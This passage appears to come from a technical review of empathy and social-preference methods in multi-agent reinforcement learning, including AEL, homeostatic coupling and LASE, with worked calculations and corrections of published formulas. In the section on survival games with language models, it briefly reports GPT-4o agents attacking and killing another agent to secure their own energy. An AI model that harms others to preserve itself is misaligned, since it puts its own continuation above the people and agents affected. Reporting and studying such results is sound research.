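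Other definitions of regret account for the partner's reactions. In *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (2022), adaptive regret compares an agent's payoff with what it would have earned by following the best of several alternative strategies from the beginning. Liu and colleagues also let the comparison strategy change over time, and prove that this regret can become negligible only if there are limits on how much that strategy varies and how much both sides remember. In *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, Arora, Dinitz and Marinov (2018) found settings where any play that does well by external regret must do badly by a version that includes reactions, and vice versa.

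AEL calculates regret by comparing each round with the best one so far, whether or not the agent could have repeated it, rather than with what another course of action would have brought. If a partner cooperates for a while and then always defects, E* stays at 1.2, although the agent can now get at most 0.4. Its regret then grows by at least 0.8 per round, even if it responds perfectly.

External regret would not explain AEL's cooperation either, even if computed from empathetic utility. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria of the transformed game, so neither has any external regret by that measure. The optimistic records determine which of the two is chosen.

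### An error in the printed change test

The check in step 6 uses an agent's last three rewards, x₁, x₂ and x₃. As printed, the formula (Equation 10) amounts to

c = (1 × x₁ + 2 × x₂ + 3 × x₃) / (x₁² + x₂² + x₃²).

According to the text, the agent stays greedy if c = 0. But the formula for c can never give 0, because rewards are never negative and three rewards of 0 leave c undefined. For any constant reward x above 0, the formula gives 2/x. Two agents that cooperate steadily each get a scaled reward of 0.6 every time, so c = 3.6/1.08, or about 3.3, and both would return to random play.

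Chen and Wang probably meant the slope of a line fitted to the rewards over time. The printed formula instead treats time as a function of reward and forces the line through the origin. Swapping time and reward would not fully correct the formula, because a line through the origin still has a slope of about 0.26 when all three rewards are 0.6. If the line is allowed an intercept, its slope for three rewards is (x₃ − x₁)/2, which is 0 when the rewards don't change.

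The published results can hardly come from the printed version. If random and greedy phases of 250 rounds alternated, two AEL agents would cooperate with each other in at most 62.5 percent of rounds, counting the quarter of random rounds in which both happen to cooperate. Chen and Wang report that they converged on cooperation. Anyone who wants to repeat the experiments also has to settle several other details:

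| As printed | Difficulty | Probable intention |
|---|---|---|
| The text restarts random play if c is not 0, the pseudocode only if c is above 0 | They differ when rewards fall | Unclear |
| The counter of greedy rounds never goes back to 0 | Later greedy phases could end after one round | At least 250 rounds in every greedy phase |
| Two actions per agent in the Ultimatum Game | The proposer has 11 possible proposals | 11 actions for the proposer, 2 for the responder |

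The second detail, taken literally, makes the first error worse. After the first 500 rounds, the agent would play one greedy round after every 250 random ones, and only about 5 percent of the rounds in a 5,000-round run would be greedy.

Chen and Wang chose the length of the greedy phase from experience. They explain that it has to be long enough for agents to be greedy together, for a selfish partner to notice their goodwill, and for competing best outcomes to fade. If it is too long, the agent explores too little when its partner changes.

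### Results in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Chen and Wang ran each pairing ten times and plotted the average choices and payoffs. The random phase lasted 250 rounds and the greedy phase at least 250.

| Pairing | Reported result |
|---|---|
| AEL with AEL | Both quickly converged on cooperation |
| Q-learner with Q-learner | Both mostly defected |
| AEL with Q-learner | The Q-learner came to cooperate after a long time |
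| AEL with a partner that switched from defecting to cooperating | AEL adjusted its behaviour |
| AEL with a partner that switched from cooperating to defecting | AEL adjusted its behaviour, but more slowly |

The calculation with records predicts the first result. The result with the Q-learner is more surprising, because a selfish agent earns more by defecting in any single round. Chen and Wang attribute it to AEL first showing goodwill and then protecting itself when the partner defects, which changes the average payoffs the Q-learner learns from.

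This can work only if AEL withholds cooperation for long enough. Suppose it cooperates with a constant defector for g rounds, then defects for h rounds before trying again. The defector averages (5g + h)/(g + h) points per round, which is less than the 3 points of mutual cooperation only if h is greater than g. By a rough calculation, an AEL agent that has previously experienced mutual cooperation cooperates about once after each reset and then returns to defecting. On the reading of the pseudocode given above, resets happen in more than half of the greedy rounds during the first half of a run, so a partner that always defects does well. Later, as resets become rarer, that partner does worse than it would by cooperating. This may be why the Q-learner took so long.

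The Q-learner's memory also matters. Chen and Wang write that agents have access to information about previous rounds, but they do not say whether the Q-learner's estimates depended on it. If the estimates depended on it, the Q-learner could learn that AEL responds to its actions. Otherwise, it could learn to cooperate only if its periods of cooperation happened to coincide with AEL's, and the result might be sensitive to its learning rate and how often it explored.

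Chen and Wang see AEL's slower response to a partner that turns hostile as a virtue, since AEL suppresses aggressive behaviour as far as possible. The slower response may simply result from how AEL keeps records. When a partner starts to defect, the record for cooperating falls only 1 percent from 1.2 after the first bad result. Further betrayals in a row don't lower it, because m goes up only when a bad result follows the best one. Every reset therefore leads the agent to cooperate again, and each time it gets 0 points while its partner gets 5.

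When a partner starts to cooperate, however, the agent cannot discover the improvement through the greedy rule alone. It has never had a good result from cooperating with this partner, so its record for cooperating is negative and it keeps defecting. It has to return to random play, where two consecutive rounds of mutual cooperation are enough to set the new record. The result for the partner that turned friendly therefore depends on a working change test.

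If the slope is the test, the pseudocode and the text imply different behavior. In the pseudocode, only rising rewards restart random play. An agent therefore starts to explore when its partner turns friendly and its rewards rise from 1 point to 5, but not when its partner turns hostile and its rewards fall. This would also make AEL slower to respond to hostility. According to the text, both changes would restart random play. Against a defector, an agent that cooperated in half of 250 random rounds would lose about 125 points compared with defecting throughout.

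Chen and Wang conclude that AEL shows goodwill while protecting its "safe payoffs". In this game, the safe payoff is the 1 point an agent can always secure by defecting. The tests support only the weaker claim that AEL eventually moves towards that payoff. How much it loses before then depends on how long the adjustment takes, and Chen and Wang give no figure for that loss.

### The even split in the Ultimatum Game

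In the Ultimatum Game, the proposer had to divide 10 points in whole numbers. The settings were the same, with ten runs of 5,000 rounds each. Two AEL agents soon agreed on an even split. With two Q-learners, the proposer tended to offer as little as it could. An AEL proposer ended up offering half to a Q-learner, and an AEL responder eventually got more from a Q-learning proposer than a Q-learning responder did.

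Chen and Wang attribute the even split to counter-empathy. When the responder receives less than the proposer, it would rather have nothing than accept, which forces the proposer to offer more. The utilities when the agents keep repeating the same division suggest that this is only part of the explanation. The calculation divides rewards by 10.

| Proposer keeps | Proposer's utility if the responder accepts | Responder's utility if it accepts |
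|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | −1 |
| 9 | 0.84 | −0.44 |
| 8 | 0.76 | 0.04 |
| 7 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

If the responder refuses, both agents get nothing, which is worth 0 to each. The responder therefore refuses offers of 0 and 1 but accepts 2 by a small margin. A selfish proposer who understood this would keep 8 points, so the responder's counter-empathy cannot force an even split.

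The AEL proposer's utility has two equal peaks, at keeping 5 and at keeping 10. It is lower between them because the proposer gives up points to a partner it cares little about or whose gains it resents. If the responder accepted every offer, the proposer would have no reason in a settled state to prefer sharing equally to taking everything. But the responder's counter-empathy leads it to refuse an offer of 0, so keeping 10 brings nothing and keeping 5 is the best proposal left. The proposer's empathy then leads it to offer half instead of 2.

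Refusals also make sharing worthwhile again after an unequal round. With a two-round window, an even split is worth 1 to the proposer only if the previous round was equal too. If the proposer took all 10 points in the previous round, an even split is worth only 0.29 to it, while taking everything again is still worth 1. A refusal gives both agents 0, which counts as an equal round, so an even split in the next round is worth 1 again.

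Chen and Wang's runs with mixed pairs fit this account better than the one they give. A Q-learning responder has no counter-empathy, yet the AEL proposer offered it half. Such a responder gains nothing by accepting an offer of 0, so it has no reason to accept consistently. A few refusals may be enough to make keeping 10 the less reliable of the two peaks. In the reverse pairing, the AEL responder used counter-empathy against a selfish proposer. Chen and Wang report only that it did better than a Q-learner in the same role, which would be true even if the offer rose only from 1 to 2.

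The fading records probably break the tie between the two peaks. Each time the proposer gets its maximum utility and is then refused when it tries to keep all 10, the record for that proposal falls by 1 percent. The regret claim requires β = 1, but then both records would stay at 1, and the proposer could try to keep all 10 again after every reset.

This calculation assumes that the responder judges each offer separately. If it had only one estimate for accepting and one for refusing, as the two actions in the printed settings suggest, it could learn whether accepting had been worthwhile on average, but not to refuse low offers and accept fair ones. Such a responder, if optimistic, would return to accepting after each reset, because its best experience of accepting was worth 1 and refusing is never worth more than 0.

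### Baselines and opponents

The Q-learner is the only other learning algorithm in these tests. It differs from AEL in its objective, optimism, resets and phases of random play, so comparing the two cannot show which difference produced cooperation. Stronger baselines existed, such as the agents in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017), which take account of how their partner learns and were presented a year before AEL at the same conference. Fixed-weight and inequity-averse agents would also have been useful, especially since an agent with envy and guilt weights of 0.5 has the same settled preferences as AEL in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

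The range of opponents is also narrow. Apart from learning agents, AEL played only partners that changed their behaviour once. It never played tit-for-tat, or an opponent that occasionally betrays it and otherwise cooperates. An occasional betrayer would be a harder test than a constant defector, because AEL's record for cooperating lasts through 18 disappointments and the rounds of cooperation keep its average up. *Online Learning in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma to Mimic Human Behavior* (Lin, 2020) used a much wider field, with bandit, contextual-bandit and reinforcement learners in one tournament. Chen and Wang's follow-up, *Artificial empathy*, added an Ultimatum Game with more than two players.

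The reliability of the results is also uncertain, because each pairing was run only ten times and the results are plotted as averages. An average cooperation rate of 80 percent could mean that every pair cooperated 80 percent of the time, or that eight pairs always cooperated and two never did. The second pattern is a real possibility because the method depends on both agents being optimistic at the same time. Even if all ten pairs had ended in cooperation, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Albarracin and colleagues ran twice as many repetitions for each pair of weights.

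## Survival games: hunting teams and food sharing

In a survival game, agents need food or energy and can get it alone or together. Chen and Wang first tested their Adaptive Empathetic Learner (AEL) in such a game because it resembles the hunting groups in which they suppose empathy arose.

### Two strong hunters and two weak ones

The game has two strong agents and two weak ones. In each round, every agent either hunts alone or names another agent as its partner. Two agents form a team only if they name each other, so no team has more than two members.

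| Hunt | Reward |
|---|---|
| Weak agent alone | 1 |
| Two weak agents | 2 |
| Strong agent alone | 3 |
| Strong and weak agent | 4 |
| Two strong agents | 6 |

These numbers fit Chen and Wang's description of the game as positive-sum only if each member of a team receives the full amount. If the members had to divide it, a team would catch exactly what its members could catch separately.

Four AEL agents trained together for 5,000 steps and ten runs, and four Q-learners did the same for comparison. The AEL agents formed two teams, each with one strong and one weak member. The Q-learners' teams did not mix strong and weak members.

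Selfish agents have good reason to pair up by strength, because a strong agent earns 6 with the other strong agent and only 4 with a weak one. Both weak agents would prefer a strong partner, but once the strong agents have chosen each other, the weak agents can only team up together. Hunting in teams therefore doesn't require empathy, and Chen and Wang expected rational agents to do it too; empathy changed only who hunted with whom.

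| Arrangement | Each strong agent | Each weak agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone alone | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Separate teams | 6 | 2 | 16 |
| Mixed teams | 4 | 4 | 16 |

The agents earn 16 points in total with either separate or mixed teams. Each strong AEL agent gave up 2 points and each weak one gained 2, so mixed teams redistributed the catch without increasing it. Chen and Wang write that the mixed teams serve the overall interests of the group, which is true only if equality is one of those interests. No agent starves in this game, whatever it earns, but equality could well be in the group's interest in a harsher one. If every hunter needed 3 points to stay alive, two agents would starve with separate teams and none with mixed teams.

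### The scale decides the prediction

A constant λ does not explain why a strong agent would accept mixed teams. With the same weight on all three others, its utility is 4 + 12λ in mixed teams and 6 + 10λ in separate ones, so it prefers mixed teams only if λ is above 1, meaning it values another agent's point more than its own. Fehr and Schmidt's guilt term can produce the same choice if β is above 0.75, because a strong agent in separate teams is 4 points ahead of both weak agents. Under AEL's similarity rule, which sets λ by how close two agents' rewards are, the choice depends on how the agents scale their rewards.

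Suppose first that all four use one common scale, (R − 1)/5, which turns the lowest reward in the game into 0 and the highest into 1. The utilities below are calculated for a settled state and don't come from Chen and Wang's experiments. In mixed teams, everyone receives 0.6 and every λ is 1, so a strong agent's utility is

4 × 0.6 = 2.4.

In separate teams, strong agents receive 1 and weak agents 0.2. The gap of 0.8 gives λ = 1 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6 between strong and weak, and a strong agent's utility is

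1 + 1 − 0.6 × (0.2 + 0.2) = 1.76.

The strong agent prefers a mixed team, as in the experiment.

However, Chen and Wang's printed formula for scaling (Equation 7) uses each agent's own lowest and highest reward. These are 3 and 6 for a strong agent, and 1 and 4 for a weak one. A reward of 4 then becomes 1/3 for the strong member of a mixed team and 1 for the weak member, so the formula treats two agents with the same catch as very unequal. λ between them is −1/3, and the strong agent's utility in mixed teams is

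1/3 + 1/3 − 1/3 × (1 + 1) = 0.

The value is about 1.78 in separate teams. The strong agents now prefer each other as partners, and the prediction is the opposite of what Chen and Wang report.

| Scaling | Strong agent, mixed | Strong agent, separate | Weak agent, mixed | Weak agent, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common scale | 2.4 | 1.76 | 2.4 | −0.8 |
| Own range | 0 | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0 |
| Own range, refused request pays 0 | 2 | 2 | 2.44 | 1 |

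Chen and Wang don't state what an agent receives when the partner it names doesn't name it back. The first two rows assume that the agent hunts alone. The last row assumes that it gets nothing, in which case the ranges become 0 to 6 and 0 to 4, and a strong agent is indifferent between the two arrangements. The published result is easiest to explain if the agents used a common scale, but implementing the formula as printed may give a different result.

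Even on the common scale, the calculation shows only which arrangement the agents would prefer once they had settled into it. With a two-round window, an agent experiences the full 2.4 only after two consecutive rounds in which both mixed teams form. Both form by chance in 1 random round in 128, so the probability of two such rounds in a row during the initial 250 random rounds is about 1.5 percent. A single such round can bring a strong agent up to 2.06, if in the previous round the weak agents hunted together and the strong agents hunted alone. This is slightly more than the 2.0 that a strong agent gets from a strong partner while the weak agents hunt alone. The agents' records of their best results could therefore favour mixed teams, but only narrowly.

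The negative weights also contribute little. If λ could not fall below 0, separate teams would be worth 2.0 to a strong agent on the common scale instead of 1.76, which is still less than 2.4. The hunting game therefore tests empathy much more than counter-empathy. Chen and Wang suggest that empathy between the two teams might also lead agents to help members of the other team, but the game has no action for this.

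### Equal rewards or equal shares of one's potential

Scaling each agent's payoffs by its own range can be a deliberate choice. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for agents whose opportunities differ. In the paper's example, two suspects face a Prisoner's Dilemma, and one has an earlier conviction that adds five years to every sentence. If that suspect defects by testifying while the other cooperates by staying silent, the defector serves five years and the cooperator three. An agent that compared the raw numbers would conclude that the defector was the victim. On each suspect's own scale, the defector gets 1, the best possible result, and the cooperator gets 0, the worst.

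They then trained ten agents in Harvest, where overpicking destroys the apples. Five earned 0.5 points per apple and five earned 1.5, and any agent could use a beam to remove another for 25 steps. Under ordinary inequity aversion, the low earners fell so far behind that the penalty made them stop moving, and the high earners took the remaining apples. Demir and colleagues also tested a method that penalises an agent when the ratio of its reward to the others' average departs from a target. With this method, both groups fired equally often, but the high earners spent more time out of the game. The low earners were apparently aiming at them, since removing a richer agent narrows the gap.

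With own-range scaling, this difference between the groups disappeared and the agents managed the apples better. But the improved method also let designers give some agents stronger social preferences than others, and it replaced global reward information with local exchange, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scaling.

The two games lead to opposite conclusions because they use different ideas of fairness. A common scale favours equal rewards, which in the hunting game means that strong agents give up part of their catch. An own-range scale favours equal use of one's opportunities, so a strong agent with 6 points and a weak one with 4 count as equally well off. The own-range scale is a weak measure for survival because Demir and colleagues take each agent's range from the best and worst levels it has reached so far. An agent that has never had much to eat therefore counts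 as thriving when it gets close to its previous best, however low that was.

### Seeing hunger and being affected by it

In the hunting game, food is only a score. Two papers by the same researchers, Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, and Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, describe agents that have to keep an internal energy level near a set point, as a body does. The agent's drive D measures how far it is from that point, and its reward is proportional to how much D falls:

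reward = c × (D before − D after),

where c is a constant. A hungry agent is rewarded for eating, while an agent that stays comfortable receives 0.

Their first task imitates an experiment in which one capuchin monkey had food and could share it through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, can eat food or pass it to a Partner that can do nothing for itself. Each agent has either high or low energy. High energy has a 10 percent chance of dropping to low at each step, and it returns only when the agent eats. The episode ends after 2,000 steps, or earlier if either agent stays low for ten consecutive steps.

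To make the Possessor care, Yoshida and Man coupled the two drives:

D = Possessor's drive + 0.5 × Partner's drive.

Because the reward is proportional to the fall in D, the coupled reward equals the Possessor's own reward plus 0.5 times the reward the Partner would receive. Their "affective empathy" is a fixed λ of 0.5. "Cognitive empathy" means the Possessor can see the Partner's energy but λ is 0. They compared all four combinations, with 20 runs each.

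| Condition | Sees Partner's energy | λ | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0 | Rarely passed food, short episodes |
| Cognitive | Yes | 0 | Much the same |
| Affective | No | 0.5 | Passed food often, long episodes |
| Full | Yes | 0.5 | Passed food mostly when the Partner was low, long episodes |

Seeing the Partner's hunger let the affective agent, which cared about that hunger, help its Partner more precisely. Without this information, the affective agent still kept its Partner alive, but did so by feeding it whether or not it was hungry. Seeing the hunger made no difference to an agent that did not care about it.

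A selfish Possessor lets its Partner starve, even though this ends the episode for both, because its reward doesn't depend on the Partner's survival. As long as it keeps eating, it stays at high energy and receives 0 at every step, so it loses no reward when the episode ends.

Helping also carries little risk here. A Possessor with high energy that passes food instead of eating has only a 10 percent chance of becoming hungry, and it can eat at the next step. The experiment shows that λ = 0 is too low and λ = 0.5 is high enough, but it gives almost no information about where the threshold lies. Yoshida and Man used 0.5 throughout.

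### Carrying food and inferring need

In a second environment, the Possessor walks along a row of five positions, with food at one end and the Partner at the other. Each agent loses 0.003 units of energy per step and gains 0.1 per meal. The episode ends if either agent's energy leaves the range from −1 to 1, so too much food can end it as well as too little.

In the 2025 version, the Possessor could also do this without direct access to the Partner's energy. It learned a decoder that inferred its own energy from its outward expressions, then applied that decoder to the Partner's expressions. The table shows how many steps the pairs lasted on average. A range means that Yoshida and Man tested two ways of showing the expressions to the agent.

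| Condition | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 342 to 356 | 295 to 368 |
| Affective | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Full | 2,625 to 2,812 | 1,125 to 1,182 |

A Partner that starts at the set point and never eats lasts 333 steps, so the cognitive agents gave almost no useful help. In the other conditions, results varied widely between runs. The 95 percent confidence interval for the affective agents with a trained decoder is ±558 steps. With 20 runs, this implies a standard deviation of roughly 1,200, so coupling probably failed to produce lasting help in some runs.

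Agents with an untrained decoder also kept their Partners alive longer. Yoshida and Man did not expect this result and could not fully explain it. One possibility is that a random decoder still gives different outputs for a hungry and a well-fed Partner, so feeding the Partner changes the Possessor's drive, though not always in the right direction.

In the third environment, both agents move around a two-dimensional field and either can feed the other. An agent whose energy falls below −0.7 cannot move. At each step, each agent also has a 0.0005 probability of an accident that lowers its energy to −0.7. An injured agent loses 0.001 energy per step, so it dies in about 300 steps unless its partner brings food. Coupled agents learned to bring food to an injured partner, but uncoupled agents did not, even when they could see the other's energy.

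That failure is more informative than the earlier ones, because here a selfish agent could benefit from mutual help. Either agent could be the next to have an accident, and both used the same network, so whatever one learned, the other learned too. They still did not learn to help each other. Perhaps a partner's help came too rarely and too long after the food was shared for the learning algorithm to connect the two.

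### How much coupling, and at what cost

Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, rebuilt the food-sharing task with a small hand-written controller that plans ahead but does not learn. The partner's distress, multiplied by λ, feeds into the agent's own distress, which affects how the agent rates possible actions. With one item of food and one decision, the agent switches from eating the food to passing it to its partner when λ reaches about 0.91.

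This is much more than the 0.5 that was enough for Yoshida and Man, and the energy levels may explain why. If the agent eats, it ends with 0.79 and its partner with 0.19. If it passes the food, they end with 0.54 and 0.44. The agent loses exactly as much as its partner gains, so helping divides the same total of 0.98 more equally, as in the hunting game. A plain weighted sum would require λ = 1 for such a transfer.

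When the agent had to fetch food and carry it along a corridor, helping did raise the pair's total energy. The helper's final energy fell from 0.745 to 0.605, while the partner's rose from 0.02 to 0.27. Sanyal also varied λ and the rate at which the agents used energy. At a low rate, the agent helped at every tested λ from 0.25 to 1. At medium and high rates, it never rescued its partner, even with λ = 1. A larger λ can increase an agent's incentive to help, but the agent still needs enough time and food to do so.

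Switching off the coupling, or feeding it a wrong value for the partner's energy, stopped all helping. Sanyal points out that in this controller, λ = 0 removes the only path from the partner's state to the agent's choices. Observation alone therefore has no effect by construction, and this result does not show that observation would be useless to an agent that could expect something in return.

### What food sharing leaves untested

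None of these food-sharing experiments includes counter-empathy. The coupling weight is always 0 or positive and stays the same whatever the partner does. Adding a negative weight would tell researchers little in the first two environments, because the Possessor controls all the food. It is seldom the poorer of the two, so it has little to envy, and spite would not change its behavior because a selfish Possessor already never passes food.

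The Partner in those environments also cannot exploit anyone, because it cannot find food, refuse to share it or pretend to be hungry. A coupled agent would presumably keep feeding a partner that could feed itself, just as an agent with a large fixed λ keeps cooperating with a defector. Researchers could test for exploitation in the two-dimensional field by adding an agent that accepts food but never gives any, and seeing whether a negative weight protects the others or only leaves more injured agents to die.

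Food is also plentiful. In the row of five positions, an agent needs one meal about every 33 steps, and the Possessor can fetch and deliver one in about ten steps, so it has time to feed both agents. This environment therefore cannot show what empathy does when there is too little food for everyone.

### When another agent's death helps

*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) places a robot in a room with a cat that moves randomly. When the two collide, which one is harmed depends on their positions. The robot earns 1 point for each step it remains operative, for up to 500 steps. The cat is the only danger, so a robot that harms it and drives it out is safe for the rest of the episode.

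The robot estimated the cat's welfare by imagining itself in the cat's place, and a selfishness setting determined how much this estimate counted. Less selfish robots harmed the cat less, but they survived for fewer steps and learned more slowly because they gave up an effective way of protecting themselves. They eventually learned to survive without harming the cat.

In a second task, a robot and a human collected nine batteries. Each one's first battery was worth 1 point, the second 0.9, the third 0.8, and so on. Taking all nine would earn one of them 5.4 points, while a split of five and four would earn them 7.4 in total, so sharing increased the sum, unlike in the hunting game. The rewards were most equal when the robot weighted both sides equally. At a selfishness of 0.25, it took fewer batteries than the human. Bussmann and colleagues ran each setting only five times, and the cat and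 the human moved at random, so neither could respond to generosity or take advantage of it.

### Survival games with language models

Later survival games often use language models, whose concern for others comes from their training or instructions rather than from a reward term. The 2025 study *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* tested the harshest case by placing two agents next to each other, each with 20 units of energy and no further supply. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 percent of trials, often knowing that the attack would kill the other agent, while Claude 3.5 Haiku shared in 83.3 percent. The difference between these two models, both now old, shows how little the situation alone determines the response.

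*You Only Align Once* (2026) uses Sugarscape, a world in which 100 agents need both sugar and spice. Half use up sugar quickly and the other half use up spice quickly, so they have to trade to survive. The study rates each agent's moral disposition from −1 (pure self-interest) to 1 (pure altruism), so even the lowest score corresponds to λ = 0, not spite.

Other designs give agents more ways to be hostile. In *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), language-model agents hunt together, divide the catch, and can rob or fight one another. Their instructions are to remember who took part in each hunt and to plan any retaliation. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* proposes a world with food, water, combat and reproduction for agents that favour their genetic relatives. It predicts that in a planned experiment, related agents will cooperate while food is plentiful, but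 scarcity may restrict cooperation to those that share more than half their genes.

### Oasis: food for two, agents for three

In an earlier experiment with scarce food, described in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) varied learning agents' social preferences during training and removed them for the test. Each training episode began by randomly dividing the agents into groups and drawing random weights for how much each agent cared about its own reward and those of its group members. Agents did not care about the rewards of other groups. Each agent saw only a noisy version of the weights, and some had better information than others.

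The noise was meant to make agents pay attention to behaviour, since an agent that doesn't know whether another is a friend has to judge the other by what it does. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents trained this way cooperated with each other even when tested with λ = 0, and defected more against a partner that always defected. Agents trained only on their own rewards learned to defect. The reciprocity required unequal information. When both agents received the same noisy view, they also ended up defecting.

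Oasis is a survival game for testing the method. Three agents each lose 1 unit of health per step, and the only food source supplies between 2.1 and 2.7 units per step, enough for two but not for three. They can eat, or attack another agent and take 5 units of its health. An agent earns 1 point for each step it is alive. When it dies, it loses 100 points and is out of play for 100 steps.

Selfishly trained agents died often, and the deaths were spread fairly evenly among them. Agents trained with random preferences died less often and earned more on average, but up to 90 percent of the deaths in an episode fell on one agent, because the other two had formed a lasting alliance and kept it away from the food. This counts as cooperation if measured by average reward, but its benefits depend on excluding one agent.

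The alliances were imperfect and slow to form. Agents that Baker trained in fixed teams of two against one controlled the food more reliably, so the weakness came from the learning, not the game. Training ran for 1,000 iterations and about 3.8 million episodes. Baker describes the Oasis results as preliminary.

All the reported experiments used weights of 0 or above. In a closing remark, Baker mentions later trials with antisocial preferences, in which agents learned to track each other's reputations much more stably, but gives no figures. A plausible explanation is that an agent has more reason to remember how each of the others has behaved if some of them may wish it harm.

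## An empathy weight that follows how a partner behaves

The similarity rule compares only the agents' rewards, so an agent using it cannot distinguish a betrayal from bad luck. To respond to its partner's behavior, an agent has to estimate how much of its own reward was due to the partner's actions.

Kong and colleagues presented a method of this kind, LASE ("Learning to balance Altruism and Self-interest based on Empathy"), at the NeurIPS conference in 2024. The successor to AEL, described in *Modeling adaptive empathy based on neutral assessment* (Chen, Zhang, Qu and Wang, 2021), also aims to combine prosocial behaviour with self-protection. Kong and colleagues did not use AEL or its successor as a baseline.

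### Crediting a partner for what it did

A LASE agent learns a value Q for each combination of actions, which estimates the reward it will collect from then on. At every step, it does the following for each partner:

1. It takes the value of what everyone actually did.
2. It keeps all the other actions fixed and works out the value for each action that the partner could have taken.
3. It averages these values, weighting each by how likely it thought the partner was to take that action.
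4. It subtracts this average from the actual value and divides the result by the gap between the partner's best and worst actions.
5. If the score is positive, it gives the partner that share of the reward it has just received. If the score is negative, it gives nothing.

With two agents, the share g is

g = (Q(actual action) − expected Q) / (highest Q − lowest Q).

In a group of N agents, it also divides by N − 1, so that it can never give away more than it has.

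If hail destroys an agent's crop regardless of what its neighbour does, all the values fall by the same amount, so the score doesn't change. Because Q includes future rewards, a partner that cleans the river in Cleanup can get credit before any apples have grown.

The score measures only the effect of an action, so a partner that helps by accident gets as much credit as one that gives something up to help. The division in step 4 also removes the size of the help, so if a partner can only help or not help, the score is the same whether its help is worth 3 points or 0.03.

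Giving away a share of one's reward is different from having a positive λ. A LASE agent trains its policy on the reward it keeps plus the gifts it receives, so it gains nothing when a partner that gives no gifts does well. Its own gifts let the partner gain when the agent does well. The designer fixes the rule for giving, so the agent can't learn to keep more by ignoring it.

### LASE in the Prisoner's Dilemma

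With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that cooperates receives 3 if its partner cooperates and 0 if its partner defects. If the agent expects its partner to cooperate with a probability of 60 percent, its expected payoff is 1.8. If the partner then cooperates, the score is (3 − 1.8)/3 = 0.4, so the agent gives away 1.2 of its 3 points and keeps 1.8. If the partner defects, the score is (0 − 1.8)/3 = −0.6, and the agent gives nothing.

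The result is the same if the agent itself defects. The partner's cooperation is then worth 5 and its defection 1, so the expected value is 3.4 and the score is again (5 − 3.4)/4 = 0.4. Kong and colleagues show that this holds for any payoffs in such a game. If the agent expected the partner to cooperate with probability q, its score is 1 − q after the partner cooperates and −q after the partner defects.

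Suppose both players use LASE and expect cooperation from each other with the same probability q. The table shows the agent's reward after gifts.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3 | 5(1 − q) |
| **Agent defects** | 5q | 1 |

An agent that exploits its partner has to give up some of the 5 points as a gift, because the partner cooperated. Cooperating is better than defecting while q is below 0.6 against a cooperator, or below 0.8 against a defector.

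If the expectations are accurate, cooperating brings 4 − 6q more than defecting on average. The agents therefore settle at q = 2/3 and earn about 2.56 points a round each, compared with 1 if both always defect and 3 if both always cooperate. They don't reach full cooperation because the gift rewards unexpected kindness, so it shrinks as cooperation becomes more predictable, and exploiting the partner becomes worthwhile again.

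Kong and colleagues compare a large gift to the pleasure people feel when someone they thought unkind helps them. One limitation of LASE is that a long record of kindness makes a friend's next kind act more predictable and so reduces the gift for it. A partner whose actions the agent predicts perfectly gets no gift. Albarracin and colleagues kept the prediction of a partner separate from concern for that partner, whereas in LASE a better prediction can reduce the gift.

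### Predicting a partner from its point of view

To calculate the expected value, a LASE agent needs the probability of each action its partner might have taken. In the simulated worlds, the agent sees only its own surroundings, not what its partner sees, so its perspective-taking module estimates these probabilities in two steps. One network estimates the partner's view from the agent's own view and the partner's identity. Another network then predicts what an agent with that view would do.

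The network that predicts actions learns from the agent's own rewards, so it starts from what the agent would do in the partner's place. The network that guesses the partner's view learns from two errors, which are the mismatch between the resulting prediction and the partner's real action, and the distance between the guessed view and the agent's own. Kong and colleagues weighted the first error 0.9 and the second 0.1. The agent needs to know its partners' actions but not their rewards.

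Kong and colleagues tested how much the guessed views distorted the gifts by using the partners' real views instead. In the Coin Game, where each of two agents can take coins that belong to the other, the average gift weight was 0.222 with guessed views and 0.193 with real ones. Using real views lowered the standard deviation from 0.186 to 0.055, so guessing had little effect on the average but made individual gifts vary much more. Kong and colleagues suggest smoothing the weights over time, which would also give the agent a longer memory of how a partner has behaved.

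Kong and colleagues also tested a version without the module, which treats all of a partner's actions as equally likely. It did slightly but not significantly worse in the simulated worlds, and it gave away more. In Cleanup, for example, the average weight was 0.457 without the module and 0.346 with it. They therefore present the module partly as a way to give away less.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the simpler version should do better. With q fixed at 1/2, cooperating earns 3 instead of 2.5 against a cooperator and 2.5 instead of 1 against a defector. Cooperation is always the better action, so two such agents would cooperate fully. But they would also keep giving half of their reward to any partner that cooperates, including one that would have cooperated without a gift.

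### What the learning rule predicts in other matrix games

Kong and colleagues also derived how two LASE agents change their probability of cooperating from round to round. They set the reward to 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. They varied T, the reward for exploiting a cooperator, from 0 to 2, and S, the reward for being exploited, from −1 to 1.

In simulations with random starting points, the agents reached full cooperation in stag hunts and in games where cooperating is always better. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game, their probability of cooperating settled above one half. In Snowdrift, a player does best by defecting against a cooperator and cooperating with a defector, as when two drivers each hope the other will clear the road.

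Much of this follows from a short calculation. For two agents with the same probability of cooperating, p, Kong and colleagues' rule moves p in proportion to

S + T + p × (1 − 2T − S).

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Snowdrift, the change stops at

p = (S + T)/(2T + S − 1),

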